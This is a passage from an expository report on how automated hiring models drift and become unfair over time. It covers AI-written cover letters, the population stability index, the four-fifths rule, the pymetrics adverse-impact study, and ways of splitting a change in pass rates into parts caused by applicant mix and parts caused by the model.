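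John then adjusted the decision thresholds separately for each group, a remedy that faces legal limits in hiring. This cut the average gap in positive predictions by about 0.026 (95% confidence interval 0.016 to 0.035) without changing the AUC. That reduction is nearly as large as the biggest yearly gap for race, so the average probably includes other characteristics John tested, such as age and employment status.

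In John's results, the gaps moved even though every model was refitted each year. The results are therefore more useful as a warning about retraining than as evidence of how an unattended model ages. How far the gaps moved depends on how the recession was simulated, so an employer shouldn't expect the same range in its own data.

### Applications written by AI

Cover letters are a clear case in hiring of a correlation that broke. Until recently, tailoring a cover letter to the job advert took time, and able and interested applicants were more willing to put in that time. Economists call such a letter a costly signal. Chatbots can now write one in seconds. Two studies have measured the resulting concept shift on Freelancer.com, a large online marketplace where people bid for short jobs.

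Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, studied proposals for coding jobs. They used a language model to measure how closely each proposal was tailored to the job post, and click data to measure how long the worker spent on it. Before large language models were in wide use, a one-standard-deviation increase in tailoring raised a worker's chance of being hired as much as lowering the bid by $26, on jobs where bids ranged from $30 to $250. Tailoring was useful to employers because it reflected effort, and effort predicted whether the worker would complete the job. After the models spread, employers' willingness to pay for tailoring fell sharply, and tailoring no longer predicted successful completion among those hired. When workers wrote proposals with the platform's own AI tool, they tended to spend less effort on the more tailored ones.

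Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, studied the launch of that tool, which the platform released without notice on April 19, 2023. Their data cover 5.8 million bids for 114,244 web programming and internet marketing jobs between January and September of that year. They measured a letter's tailoring by how much its distinctive words overlapped with those in the job post. Only workers on certain membership plans could use the tool, so the researchers compared them with everyone else before and after the launch. They estimate that using the tool raised a letter's tailoring by 1.31 standard deviations, which would lift an average letter above about 90% of the others if tailoring followed a bell curve.

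Workers who had previously written well-tailored letters gained less from the tool, so letters became more alike. The correlation between tailoring and callbacks fell by 52%, starting in the first month. It also fell for letters written without the tool, because employers couldn't tell them apart from letters written with it. Employers relied more on workers' reputation scores, which summarise past work on the platform, and the correlation between reputation and callbacks rose by 22%.

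These employers could adjust because they were reading the letters and seeing the results. A scoring model fitted in 2022 would have kept giving the same credit for tailoring, and so favoured AI-written letters because they contained more of what used to predict success. Retraining might have shifted the model's weight to work history, as the employers did. Cui and colleagues note that this shift may favour established workers over newcomers, which would matter at the support employer, where most applicants are now entry-level.

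How much this harms hiring is less certain. Galdin and Silbert estimated a model of the market from data collected before language models spread, then simulated what would happen if written proposals carried no information. In the simulation, employers hired workers in the top fifth of ability 19% less often and those in the bottom fifth 14% more often. But Cui and colleagues found no change in overall hiring or job completion in the five months after the launch, a result they call preliminary. They cite an earlier study of a similar market in which non-generative writing software helped people get work without making employers less satisfied, but also a laboratory experiment in which generative AI made screening less accurate.

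All of this evidence on real hiring comes from freelance work, where employers can see a record of past jobs and ratings. An employer hiring support staff often has only the application, so it may have less other information to rely on. A résumé may remain more informative than a letter because the employer can check its dates and job titles, but a chatbot can rewrite the résumé's descriptions of past work just as easily.

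### The population stability index

Lenders can't wait two years to learn that a model has stopped working, so they monitor the data going into it. Their usual measure is the population stability index. The analyst divides applicants into bands, which can be ranges of the score or categories such as entry-level and experienced, and compares the share of applicants in each band with the share in the baseline. If $q_j$ is the old share in band $j$ and $p_j$ is the new one, the index is

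$$\text{PSI} = \sum_j (p_j - q_j)\,\ln\frac{p_j}{q_j}$$

Every band whose share has risen or fallen adds a positive amount to the index, so the index is zero only if no share has changed.

At the support employer, entry-level applicants have risen from 50% to 74% of the pool and experienced applicants have fallen from 50% to 26%. The index is

$$0.24 \times \ln\frac{0.74}{0.50} + (-0.24) \times \ln\frac{0.26}{0.50} \approx 0.094 + 0.157 = 0.251$$

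du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues (2023), in *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures*, credit the customary cut-offs to a text by Lewis. A value below 0.1 means no substantial change, a value from 0.1 to 0.25 means a small change, and anything higher means a substantial one. The support employer is just over the upper line.

The choice of bands strongly affects the index. Dividing the same applicants into Groups A and B gives an index of 0.72, while dividing them by group and experience gives 1.04. *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Credit Risk Modeling* (2025) warns that a single small band can also set off an alarm. If applicants with no work history rise from 1% to 8% of the pool, that band alone adds 0.15 to the index.

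The cut-offs take no account of how many applicants there are. Yurdakul (2018), in *Statistical Properties of Population Stability Index*, notes that people use them without reference to error rates, meaning how often they produce false alarms or miss real changes. Potgieter, van Zyl and colleagues (2023), in *The Population Resemblance Statistic*, find that they call for a new model too often in small samples and not often enough in large ones. The reason is that two random samples from an unchanged population will never have exactly the same shares. With $B$ bands, $n$ applicants in the baseline and $m$ in the new period, the formula given by Karasan and Hekimoğlu (2026), in *Statistical Properties and Power Analysis of Divergence Measures*, implies that the index will average about

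$$(B-1)\left(\frac{1}{n}+\frac{1}{m}\right)$$

when nothing has changed. For ten bands and 1,000 applicants in each period, this is 0.018, and chance alone will push the index above 0.034 only about one time in twenty. A reading of 0.08 would therefore be strong evidence of a real shift, yet the customary rule would dismiss it. With 72 applicants in each period, the average is 0.25, so an employer monitoring a single small position could expect to be near the upper line every quarter for no reason at all. Karasan and Hekimoğlu recommend at least 400 people in each sample before relying on this approximation, which few single job openings will attract.

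Even with a better cut-off, the index would not measure accuracy, because its formula does not include outcomes. Suppose the support employer's model correctly predicts a 50% chance of success for entry-level applicants and 70% for experienced ones. The index is 0.25 only because the mix of applicants has changed. Now suppose the mix had stayed at half and half, but only 30% of entry-level applicants would succeed. The index would be zero, even though the model would overestimate the chances of half the pool by 20 percentage points. AI-written letters would probably raise an index based on tailoring, and the rise would be the same whether or not the better letters still came from better workers.

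### Frequent alarms and harmless shifts

Critics of constant monitoring can argue that an employer will get many alarms, many of them about harmless changes. Using formal statistical tests instead of the customary cut-offs doesn't solve this. Du Pisanie and colleagues describe a lender with 100,000 customers in each period, whose share of men rises from 50% to 50.5%. A standard test gives a p-value of 0.15% and so rejects the hypothesis that the population is stable, though most lenders would not care about the difference. An employer that tests 20 inputs every quarter at the 5% level should also expect about one false alarm a quarter, even if nothing changes.

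Shifts can also offset each other. Du Pisanie and colleagues describe shifts in two inputs, one raising predicted risk and the other lowering it, so that the average prediction hardly changes. Monitoring each input would produce two alarms, while monitoring only the average would produce none. Neither result shows whether the predictions are still right for individual applicants.

Credit scoring practice also supports constant rebuilding less than Hand suggests. Hand writes that lenders update their rules every few months because performance degrades. In the same debate, Gayler reports that lenders commonly use a model for three years and sometimes for more than five. Gayler explains that modellers try to anticipate changes in the data and design models that are insensitive to them. They prefer inputs that predict default on their own to complicated combinations, and they limit the influence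 of patterns found by automatic search that nobody can explain. This is close to the psychologists' advice to rely on relationships that have a reason to last, although credit modellers don't claim to measure a trait.

Rahman and Tabassum also accept part of the criticism. They argue that not all drift calls for retraining, and their monitoring rule uses both the size of the shift and the accuracy of the predictions. An employer can't apply that rule until it has outcomes to check the predictions against, and until then it can measure only the shift in the inputs.

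The alarm is still useful if the employer treats it as a reason to investigate. Du Pisanie and colleagues advise finding out why the data have changed before deciding what to do, since the index can't distinguish a new kind of applicant from a change in how the data were recorded. At the support employer, the rise in entry-level applicants is less worrying than an index of 0.25 suggests, because they already made up half the pool at launch. Entry-level applicants from Group B are a bigger concern because they have gone from 10% of the pool to 54%. If the model was wrong about them from the start, that error now affects more than half of all applicants.

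## The case for watching selection rates in every position

The support employer waits six months for the first ratings of its new staff and never gets ratings for the 900 applicants it turns away each quarter. But as soon as it draws up a shortlist, it knows how many people from Group A and Group B are on it. Many specialists in discrimination law and auditing therefore want employers to look first at selection rates, which require no outcome data. The employer should count people at the pass mark, because that is where the score excludes them.

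Supporters of monitoring selection rates argue that performance ratings and stability indexes can miss the people a score keeps out. Performance ratings show when an employer has hired the wrong people, but they give hardly any evidence that a model is wrongly rejecting capable applicants from Group B. A stability index can show that Group B has grown, but not that the model has started rejecting more of its members.

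On this view, employers should also calculate selection rates separately for each position, because people apply for a particular job, not to the company as a whole. Under the Guidelines, as published in the eCFR, all but the smallest employers should keep records for each job showing whether its selection process has adverse impact.

### The four-fifths rule

The impact ratio of group $g$ is $s_g/s_{\max}$, where $s_g$ is the group's selection rate and $s_{\max}$ is the highest rate of any group. Under the version of the Guidelines that the EEOC applies, federal agencies generally regard a ratio below four-fifths (0.8) as evidence of adverse impact. The EEOC's *Questions & Answers*, a commentary that five federal agencies adopted in 1979, gives the example of an employer that hires 48 of 80 White applicants and 12 of 40 Black applicants. The selection rates are 60% and 30%, so the impact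 ratio for Black applicants is 0.5.

The commentary calls this a rule of thumb, not a legal definition. One reason is that the ratio depends heavily on how many people pass. In another of its examples, a ban on applicants with arrest records disqualifies 10% of Hispanic people and 4% of non-Hispanic White people. The ratio of their pass rates is 90% to 96%, or 0.94, well above the threshold. But Hispanic applicants are two and a half times as likely to be disqualified, and the agencies would treat the ban as having adverse impact.

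The ratio can also fall just because an employer becomes more selective. Suppose scores in both groups follow a bell curve with the same spread, and Group B's average is 0.15 standard deviations lower. An employer that selects 30% of Group A will select 25% of Group B, for a ratio of 0.83. If it selects only 10% of Group A, it will select 7.6% of Group B, and the ratio drops to 0.76. Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026) reports that companies receive nearly three times as many applications for entry-level jobs as in 2022. If an employer fills the same number of openings from three times as many similar applicants, its ratio could fall below the four-fifths line without any change to its model.

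### Allowing for chance

Another problem is that one hire can reverse the comparison when numbers are small. The commentary describes an employer that hires 16 of 80 White applicants and 3 of 20 Black applicants. The Black selection rate is 0.75 times the White rate, but it would have been the higher of the two if the employer had hired one more Black applicant and one fewer White applicant. The agencies would not assume adverse impact from these figures alone.

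The usual check is a two-sample z-test, which compares the gap in selection rates with the gap that chance would typically produce:

$$z = \frac{s_{\max}-s_g}{e}, \qquad e = \sqrt{p\,(1-p)\,\frac{n_g+n_{\max}}{n_g\,n_{\max}}}$$

Here $e$ is the typical size of a chance gap (the standard error), $n_g$ and $n_{\max}$ are the numbers of applicants in the two groups, and $p$ is the selection rate of both groups combined. A $z$ of 1.96 or more is significant at the 5% level.

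Suppose the support employer, which now has 400 applicants from Group A and 600 from Group B, hires 48 people from A and 52 from B. The selection rates are 12% and 8.7%, and the ratio is 0.72. But $z$ is only 1.72, and chance alone would produce a gap this large in about one quarter out of twelve. If the next quarter's figures are the same, the two quarters together give a $z$ of 2.43. Under the Guidelines, agencies may consider evidence from a longer period when the numbers are too small to be reliable.

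The agencies don't usually require a significance test. They explain in their commentary that when an employer selects few people, a test will often fail to confirm even a large real difference. They recommend a test when an employer selects large numbers of people, because a ratio above 0.8 can still count as adverse impact if the gap is significant both statistically and in practice.

### The pymetrics study

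*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) applied both tests to real screening decisions, using records from pymetrics, a vendor that assesses applicants through online games. The data cover 4,197,168 applications from 3,372,132 people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022.

Applicants play 12 or 16 games meant to measure traits such as processing speed, planning and willingness to take risks. To build a model, pymetrics trains it to distinguish the game results of at least 50 current employees in the role from random profiles in its database. The model gives each applicant a score between 0 and 1, and pymetrics recommends those who score above 0.5. On average, it did not recommend 41.8% of applications. Bommasani and colleagues treat this as rejection because positions received an average of 2,404 applications and recruiters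 could not have read them all. Some employers divided the scores into finer bands, so they did not always use the 0.5 cutoff.

Adverse impact should have been hard to find in these models. The games don't include questions about race or use anything like a name or a home address, and pymetrics tries to remove group differences from each model before releasing it. In a study that pymetrics funded, outside researchers confirmed that the company had constrained the seven models they inspected to avoid adverse impact.

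When Bommasani and colleagues pooled all the applications, they found no adverse impact. The models recommended 58.3% of applications from White applicants, 56.8% from Hispanic applicants, 53.3% from Asian applicants and 52.5% from Black applicants. The lowest ratio to the White rate was 0.90, for Black applicants. The finding agreed with an earlier analysis by pymetrics's own researchers.

They then tested each position separately, counting adverse impact only if the ratio was below 0.8 and the gap was statistically significant. Of the positions they could test, 10.6% had adverse impact against Black applicants. Those positions received 25.9% of all applications from Black applicants, and 30.7% of Black applicants applied to at least one of them. Stanford HAI's summary incorrectly gives the 25.9% as a share of applicants. For Asian applicants, 5.3% of positions had adverse impact, and those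 positions received 14.7% of Asian applicants' applications. If the models had recommended both groups at the rate of the most-selected group in each of these positions, another 11,513 applications from Black applicants and 29,320 from Asian applicants would have advanced.

The earlier pymetrics analysis contained a hint of this result, reporting an average Black–White ratio of 0.93 with a standard deviation of 0.10 across models. If the ratios followed a bell curve, about one model in ten would have been below 0.8, even though the average was well above it.

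### Many tests and small positions

Anyone who tests hundreds of positions will find some significant gaps by chance. Bommasani and colleagues could test 772 positions for Black applicants, and at the 5% level about 39 of those tests would come out significant even if there were no real differences. They therefore used the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which limits the expected share of false findings among all the significant ones. The analyst lists the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the $k$th of $m$ with

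$$\frac{k}{m} \times 0.05$$

In a batch of 100 tests, the limit is 0.0005 for the smallest p-value, 0.001 for the second smallest and 0.005 for the tenth smallest. The analyst finds the largest p-value that is within its limit, and counts it and all the smaller ones as significant.

The correction reduced the number of positions with adverse impact against Black applicants from 136 (17.6%) to 82 (10.6%). Bommasani and colleagues suggest that the uncorrected figure may matter just as much legally, because the EEOC can choose to investigate only the employers whose positions fail the test.

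Bommasani and colleagues also left out positions with fewer than 30 applicants who had reported their race. The 10.6% is therefore a share of 772 positions, not of all 1,746, and the rest may or may not have had adverse impact. Even in the positions they included, the test can miss large gaps. If a position had 30 Black applicants and 300 White applicants, and the model recommended 58% of the White applicants, the ratio of the Black rate to the White rate would have to fall to about 0.68 before the gap became significant, even without the correction.

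A gap of a given size is easier to confirm in a position with more applicants, which may partly explain why a tenth of positions received a quarter of Black applicants' applications. Those 82 positions averaged 488 applications from Black applicants, while the other testable positions averaged no more than about 166. Because pymetrics used only 555 models across all the positions, the 82 positions are not 82 separate modelling failures.

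The results varied by occupation:

| Occupation | Positions tested for Black applicants | Average ratio for Black applicants | Adverse impact against Black applicants | Adverse impact against Asian applicants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Management | 34 | 0.87 | 14.7% | 0.0% |
| Business and finance | 115 | 0.83 | 13.9% | 7.1% |
| Computing and mathematics | 48 | 0.81 | 16.7% | 11.5% |
| Architecture and engineering | 8 | 0.65 | 25.0% | 10.0% |
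| Legal | 11 | 0.82 | 18.2% | 8.3% |
| Sales | 64 | 0.94 | 3.1% | 1.5% |
| Office and administrative support | 41 | 0.83 | 7.3% | 4.7% |
| Other occupations | 26 | 0.84 | 0.0% | 3.6% |
| No occupation recorded | 425 | 0.84 | 10.4% | 4.9% |
| All positions | 772 | 0.84 | 10.6% | 5.3% |

Averaging by occupation would have hidden nearly all of these gaps. Only architecture and engineering has an average ratio below 0.8, and that average is based on eight positions. Computing's average of 0.81 just passes the four-fifths rule, but one in six computing positions fails it. More than half of the tested positions had no occupation recorded, so the table is less informative about occupations than it looks.

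Comparing selection rates by race and sex together can reveal gaps that comparing by either alone misses. The federal commentary doesn't require employers to compare subgroups such as Black women. In the pymetrics data, 8.5% of tested positions had adverse impact against Black women, and those positions received 43.8% of Black women's applications. Part of the increase over comparing by race or sex alone may come from comparing more groups, which tends to raise the highest selection rate and lower the other groups' ratios to it.

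### How pooling hides a gap

Stanford HAI explains why pooled and separate results differ using the example of a vendor whose tool favours Black applicants for warehouse jobs and rejects them for finance jobs. Suppose 200 people from each of two groups, A and B, apply for each job. The model recommends 120 people from Group B and 80 from Group A for the warehouse, and the reverse for finance. The ratio of the lower selection rate to the higher is 0.67 for each job, with Group A at a disadvantage in the warehouse and Group B in finance. Across both jobs, the model recommends 200 of 400 people from each group, so the pooled ratio is 1.

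At pymetrics, positions with small gaps probably outweighed those with large ones. Large gaps in opposite directions were probably not the main cause, because if they had been common, many positions would have had adverse impact against White applicants, and only four did. The position-level ratios are also stricter because they compare each group with the group that had the highest selection rate in that position, so even White applicants averaged only 0.96.

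Pooling can also hide a gap that runs the same way in every job, if the groups apply for different jobs:

| Job | Group A applicants | Group A recommended | Group B applicants | Group B recommended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse | 1,000 | 800 (80%) | 3,000 | 1,800 (60%) |
| Finance | 3,000 | 1,200 (40%) | 1,000 | 300 (30%) |
| Both | 4,000 | 2,000 (50%) | 4,000 | 2,100 (52.5%) |

Group B's ratio is 0.75 in both jobs, but the group has the higher selection rate overall because most of its members apply for the job that is easier to get. Bommasani and colleagues recommend that regulators and auditors measure adverse impact for each position. They criticise New York City's audit rule because its official example appears to merge data from different positions and employers.

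### When people start applying for different jobs

Suppose that Group B's applicants in the table switch, so that 1,000 apply to the warehouse and 3,000 to finance. If the model recommends the same proportion of them for each job as before, it will recommend 1,500 of the 4,000, or 37.5%, and Group B's pooled ratio will fall to 0.75. A company that monitored only the pooled ratio would think a gap had just opened, although both jobs had the same gap all along.

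A change in which jobs people apply for can also change how many of them face adverse impact, even if no model changes. In the pymetrics data, 3.1% of sales positions had adverse impact against Black applicants, compared with 16.7% of computing positions. If Black applicants moved from sales to computing, and their applications were spread evenly across the positions in each occupation, about five times as many of those applications would go to positions with adverse impact.

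That calculation assumes each position's ratio stays the same when new people apply, which may be wrong. People who used to apply for sales jobs may play the games differently from those who already apply for computing jobs. The study can't test the assumption, because Bommasani and colleagues combined four years of applications and did not measure how any position's ratio changed. Some of the 82 positions may have had adverse impact from the start, and others may have developed it as their applicants changed.

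Combining years can hide a new gap just as combining positions can. If a position's applicant numbers and Group A selection rate held steady, and its ratio was 0.95 for three years and 0.70 in the fourth, the ratio for all four years would be 0.89. An employer with few applicants per position needs several quarters of data to rule out chance, but the longer it waits, the more the old applicants dilute any change among the new ones.

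### Real differences in qualification

Critics of this monitoring object that groups may differ in qualifications. If fewer of Group B's applicants can do the job, a score that works well will select fewer of them. In the earlier sample-call example, a test that predicted success equally well for both groups still had adverse impact when more of Group A passed. An employer that replaced the test in response could end up with worse staff. The Justice Department goes further in its 2026 opinion against the Guidelines. According to OPM (2026), it objects that the Guidelines encourage employers to take race into account.

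The rule can also count against an employer that tries to widen its applicant pool. Suppose 100 people from each of Groups A and B apply, and 50 from each pass. The employer then advertises more widely to Group B and attracts another 100 applicants, of whom 20 pass. It has selected 40% more people from Group B than before, but the group's selection rate has fallen from 50% to 35%, and the ratio to 0.70. Under the Guidelines, a gap might not amount to adverse impact if special recruiting has made a group's applicants atypical.

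Supporters of monitoring reply that a low ratio is a reason to ask for justification, not proof of bias. The EEOC commentary says the four-fifths rule supports only an initial inference and a request for more information. The employer can then answer with evidence of validity. If two available procedures are about equally valid, though, the Guidelines tell the employer to use the one with less adverse impact. *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* (Burrows, 2026) frames the legal question as whether a screening tool measures what the job requires. Charlotte Burrows, a former EEOC chair, adds that AI tools can reject qualified people for reasons even the employer can't adequately explain.

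This reply is convincing as far as it goes, but it means selection rates alone can't settle the matter. They can also give false reassurance. The personality quiz in the earlier example selected both groups at equal rates, yet it predicted nothing and underestimated Group B. The Guidelines also call for looking first at the whole selection process for a job, but Bommasani and colleagues saw only the pymetrics recommendations, so they don't know whom the employers finally hired.

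The researchers also had no measure of applicants' ability or the models' validity, and they say their findings don't necessarily mean that any employer broke the law. But it is hard to assume that the gaps reflect ability, because pymetrics trained its models to recognise people who resembled an employer's chosen staff, and that resemblance doesn't necessarily mean someone would do the job well. An employer with adverse impact in one of these positions would need evidence that the applicants its model recommended were better at the work than those it rejected.

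## Whether a new gap comes from the model or from who applies

Two years after launch, the support employer's model still passes 40% of entry-level applicants and 70% of experienced ones. At each level it passes Group A and Group B at the same rate, just as it did at launch. But the pass rates for the whole groups have moved apart:

| Applicants who pass | At launch | Two years later |
|---|---|---|
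| Group A | 440 of 800 (55%) | 220 of 400 (55%) |
| Group B | 110 of 200 (55%) | 258 of 600 (43%) |

Group B's impact ratio has fallen from 1 to 0.78, below the four-fifths line. Chance is a very unlikely explanation, since $z$ is about 3.7. Raghavan and Kim (2026) observe that many developers use the four-fifths ratio to judge whether a tool complies with discrimination law. By that standard the model no longer complies, although nobody has changed it. Group B's pass rate fell because nine-tenths of its applicants are now entry-level, up from half at launch.

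### Splitting a change into mix and within-level parts

An employer might at first notice only that its overall pass rate has dropped from 55% to 47.8% while Group B has grown from a fifth of applicants to three-fifths. It would be natural to blame the drop on Group B's growth. A formula from Taturyan, Laclau and Clémençon (2026), in *A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability*, rules this out. If the groups pass at rates $r_A$ and $r_B$, and Group B's share of applicants is $\pi$, the overall pass rate is

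$$P(\pi) = r_A + \pi\,(r_B - r_A)$$

In their example, a model passes 80% of one group and 40% of the other, so the overall pass rate falls from 80% to 40% as the second group grows from none of the applicants to all of them. The overall rate stays the same throughout only if both groups pass at the same rate. At the support employer, both groups passed at 55% at launch, so growth in Group B alone would have left the overall rate at 55%. The pass rate must therefore have changed within at least one group.

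The formula assumes that a group keeps the same mix of people as it grows, which is rarely quite true. Taturyan and colleagues trained income classifiers on Californians and applied them to 11 other states with different racial make-ups. Even their method designed to hold the overall rate constant let it vary a little, which they attributed to the states differing in more than the proportion of each group.

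To find out what changed within Group B, the employer can reweight the baseline, keeping each level's pass rate from launch but applying today's mix of levels. Let $w_k$ be the share of Group B's applicants at level $k$ and $r_k$ their pass rate, with a prime for today's figures. The change in the group's pass rate is then

$$s' - s = \sum_k (w'_k - w_k)\,r_k + \sum_k w'_k\,(r'_k - r_k)$$

The first sum is the mix part and the second is the within-level part. For Group B the mix part is 0.4 × 0.40 − 0.4 × 0.70, or −12 percentage points, and the within-level part is zero.

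If the pass rate for Group B's entry-level applicants had also fallen, from 40% to 35%, Group B's overall pass rate would be 38.5%, down 16.5 points. The formula attributes 12 of those points to the change in mix and 4.5 to the within-level change. The employer could equally well calculate the mix effect at today's pass rates, which would make the split 14 and 2.5. The two-point difference comes from both changes together, because the extra entry-level applicants also faced a lower pass rate.

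Demographers and sociologists know this split as the Kitagawa decomposition, and economists use a regression version called Oaxaca–Blinder. Oaxaca and Sierminska (2023), in *Oaxaca-Blinder Meets Kitagawa*, examine the link between the two. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) applies the Kitagawa version to changes in how exposed labour demand is to AI, and lists the interaction as a third part. An employer that also lists the interaction separately can see how much of its result depends on the order of calculation.

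The order can reverse the conclusion. Suppose a retrained model passes 50% of Group B's entry-level applicants and 45% of its experienced ones. The group's overall pass rate is then 49.5%, 5.5 points lower than at launch.

| Pass rates used to value the change of mix | Mix part | Within-level part | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch rates (40% and 70%) | −12.0 | +6.5 | −5.5 |
| Today's rates (50% and 45%) | +2.0 | −7.5 | −5.5 |

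In the first calculation, the new applicants lowered Group B's pass rate and the retrained model partly offset the drop. In the second, the new applicants raised the rate and the retrained model caused the whole drop. Both calculations are arithmetically correct. The results differ because the old model favoured experienced applicants and the retrained one slightly favours beginners.

Quintero, Shreekumar and colleagues (2026), in *Do covariates explain why these groups differ?*, found such reversals in real data. In 139 subsets of intensive-care records, they split the difference in death rates between men and women into a part explained by the patients' condition on admission and an unexplained part. When they switched the reference group from one sex to the other, at least one part changed sign in 27 subsets with linear regression and in 76 with a large pretrained model. Most of the reversals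 could have been noise, since only 2 of the 27 and 19 of the 76 were significant at the 5% level. They advise always reporting both directions. An employer that gets opposite signs should look directly at the pass rate for each level instead of relying on a single split of the gap.

### Replaying stored applicants

A within-level change doesn't prove that the model changed. If Group B's entry-level pass rate has fallen from 40% to 35%, the vendor may have adjusted the model, or today's beginners may have weaker applications than the beginners at launch. The employer can separate these explanations by scoring stored applicants again. In the most informative version, it runs both batches of applicants through both models:

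| Group B entry-level applicants who pass | Old model | Current model |
|---|---|---|
| Launch applicants | 40% | 38% |
| Today's applicants | 37% | 35% |

With these invented figures, the model accounts for two points of the fall and the applicants for three, whichever way the employer calculates the split. Real results usually won't add up so neatly, for the same reason that the mix and within-level parts don't.

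Replay is especially useful for positions with few applicants. The same applicant data goes through both models, so chance differences in who applied can't explain a difference in the results. If the system has no random element, a change in even one stored applicant's score proves that something in the system has changed. Finding out how much the change matters for other applicants still takes a larger batch.

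For this, the employer has to keep the original applications from launch. If it keeps only the fields that the software extracted from each CV, it will miss any change in how the software reads CVs. It should also record the old pass mark, because a new pass mark changes pass rates even if every score stays the same. If a vendor has withdrawn the old model, the employer can still compare the launch applicants' stored scores with their scores from the new model, but it can't find out how the old model would have scored today's applicants.

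A replay can't show which model is better because it doesn't use outcomes. Even if the employer has ratings for some of the stored applicants, a retrained model may have been trained on those applicants, in which case it will look more accurate on them than on new ones.

Once outcomes are available for new applicants, the employer can also split a change in accuracy by source. *A hierarchical decomposition for explaining ML performance discrepancies* (2024) gives a method that separates the effects of changes in a few baseline variables, changes in the other data among people with the same baseline values, and changes in the outcome among people with the same data. Only the last of these would be concept shift. At the support employer, the baseline variables could be group and qualification level.

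### Whether the qualification level should count

Equal pass rates within each level show that the model isn't causing the gap only if the level matters for the job. In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), a power company required a high school diploma for promotion, which shut out many Black employees. The US Supreme Court found that the requirement had little to do with job performance. *Omitted and Included Variable Bias in Tests for Disparate Impact* (Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues, 2018) uses the case to illustrate included-variable bias, an error in the use of statistical controls. An analyst who compared Black and White employees only within the same education level would have missed the harm, because the education requirement caused it.

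The support employer could make the same mistake. In the estimates by Sackett and colleagues, years of experience had an average validity of only 0.07, so the employer can't assume that experienced applicants deserve a pass rate 30 points higher. Suppose that 60% of applicants at each level would succeed. The model is then rejecting beginners more often without good reason, and comparing the groups only within each level hides a 12-point disadvantage for Group B. The model would have had this flaw at launch, when it affected both groups equally, and the change in applicants would have turned it into a group difference.

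Leaving out a relevant factor may lead to the opposite error, where the analyst sees discrimination that isn't there. Jung and colleagues try to avoid both errors by controlling only for each person's estimated chance of the outcome. They estimate that chance from all the available data, compare decisions for people with similar chances, and then test how far an unrecorded factor could change the result. At the support employer, if everyone has a 60% chance of success, the analyst compares all applicants together and finds the full 12-point gap. If experienced applicants succeed 70% of the time and beginners 50%, the analyst compares applicants only with others of the same experience level, and the gap disappears.

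They tried the method on 2.2 million police stops of pedestrians in New York. Officers searched Black and Hispanic people more often than White people who were equally likely to be carrying a weapon. The differences were substantially larger than those from an ordinary regression that controlled for every recorded variable. An employer would find the method harder to apply because it has no ratings for the people it rejected and must guess at their chances of doing well in the job.

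Even if experience predicts performance, it may reflect how earlier employers treated people. *Systemic Discrimination* (Bohren, Hull and Imas, 2022) tested this by having hiring managers rate three sets of résumés for entry-level jobs. The first set had distinctively White names, and the second had distinctively Black names with the same distribution of work experience. The third had Black names and less experience, in line with an earlier study's finding that Black applicants got less far in applying for such jobs than equally qualified White applicants.

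The managers rated the third set about 20% of a standard deviation below the first, even though the researchers had told them how the difference in experience arose. The first two sets got nearly the same ratings, so most of the gap came from experience and not from a direct reaction to the names. In a later version of the paper, Bohren and colleagues report a field experiment in which discrimination was greater against inexperienced workers, which kept them from gaining the experience that later employers rewarded.

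Bohren and colleagues conclude that anyone measuring discrimination has to state what "equally qualified" means. At the support employer, it could mean equal experience, an equal chance of doing the job well now, or equal ability before anyone had a chance to gain experience. Validity evidence concerns the second meaning. Even if a revalidation study confirmed that experience predicts good ratings, the employer could still be passing on the effects of other firms' discrimination.

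### Which fairness measures move when success rates change

The applicants in a group can also change in ways that no recorded level captures. For example, a competitor may have started hiring the best people in Group B, so fewer of those who still apply would do well. *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift* (Asiaee and Aryan, 2026) analyses label shift that happens separately in each group.

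Two rates describe how a pass mark treats a group. The true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of applicants who would succeed that it passes, and the false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of those who would fail that it passes. If a proportion $\pi_g$ of group $g$ would succeed, the group's selection rate is

$$s_g = \text{TPR}_g\,\pi_g + \text{FPR}_g\,(1-\pi_g)$$

Label shift changes a group's success rate, $\pi_g$, but not the distribution of features among its successful members or among its unsuccessful ones. TPR and FPR therefore stay fixed, and groups that had equal error rates before the shift still do. The selection rate changes with $\pi_g$. The table below applies the formula to the earlier listening test and to a more accurate one. Both groups start with a 60% success rate, and Group B's then falls to 40%.

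| Test | Group A passing | Group B passing after the change | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listening test (TPR 70%, FPR 30%) | 54% | 46% | 0.85 |
| More accurate test (TPR 80%, FPR 20%) | 56% | 44% | 0.79 |

Only the more accurate of the two tests falls below the four-fifths line. Each ten-point fall in a group's success rate lowers its selection rate by ten points times TPR minus FPR, so the drop is larger for a more accurate test. The share of passing applicants who would succeed also changes, as the first listening-test example showed.

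Asiaee and Aryan prove that a fixed rule with any predictive power cannot give equal selection rates both before and after such a change, except by coincidence. If the two groups have the same error rates, selection rates stay equal only when both groups' success rates move by the same number of percentage points. In their simulations, the gap in error rates stayed at about 0.03 while the gap in selection rates grew from almost nothing to more than 0.2. They built the data to satisfy their assumption, so the simulations confirm the algebra but don't show that real applicants change in this way.

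They also tested a correction that sets a separate pass mark for each group. In one simulation it cut the gap in selection rates from 0.106 to 0.020 but widened the gap in error rates from 0.029 to about 0.15. An employer using it would also face legal limits on treating groups differently. Asiaee and Aryan warn against using a shift in success rates to dismiss complaints that have other causes. An employer that attributes a gap to such a shift should have evidence that Group B's success rate fell.

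The support employer's own change is of a different kind, because the mix of levels has shifted. Suppose that 50% of beginners and 70% of experienced applicants would succeed. Among those who would, the model passes 52% of the beginners and 80% of the experienced. Among those who wouldn't, it passes 28% and 47%. These figures are the same in both groups and give the familiar pass rates of 40% and 70%, yet every measure for Group B as a whole has moved:

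| Measure | Group A, both dates | Group B, launch | Group B, two years later |
|---|---|---|---|
| All applicants who pass | 55% | 55% | 43% |
| Applicants who would succeed and pass, as a share of all who would succeed | 68% | 68% | 56% |
| Applicants who would fail and pass, as a share of all who would fail | 35% | 35% | 29% |
| Passing applicants who would succeed | 75% | 75% | 67% |

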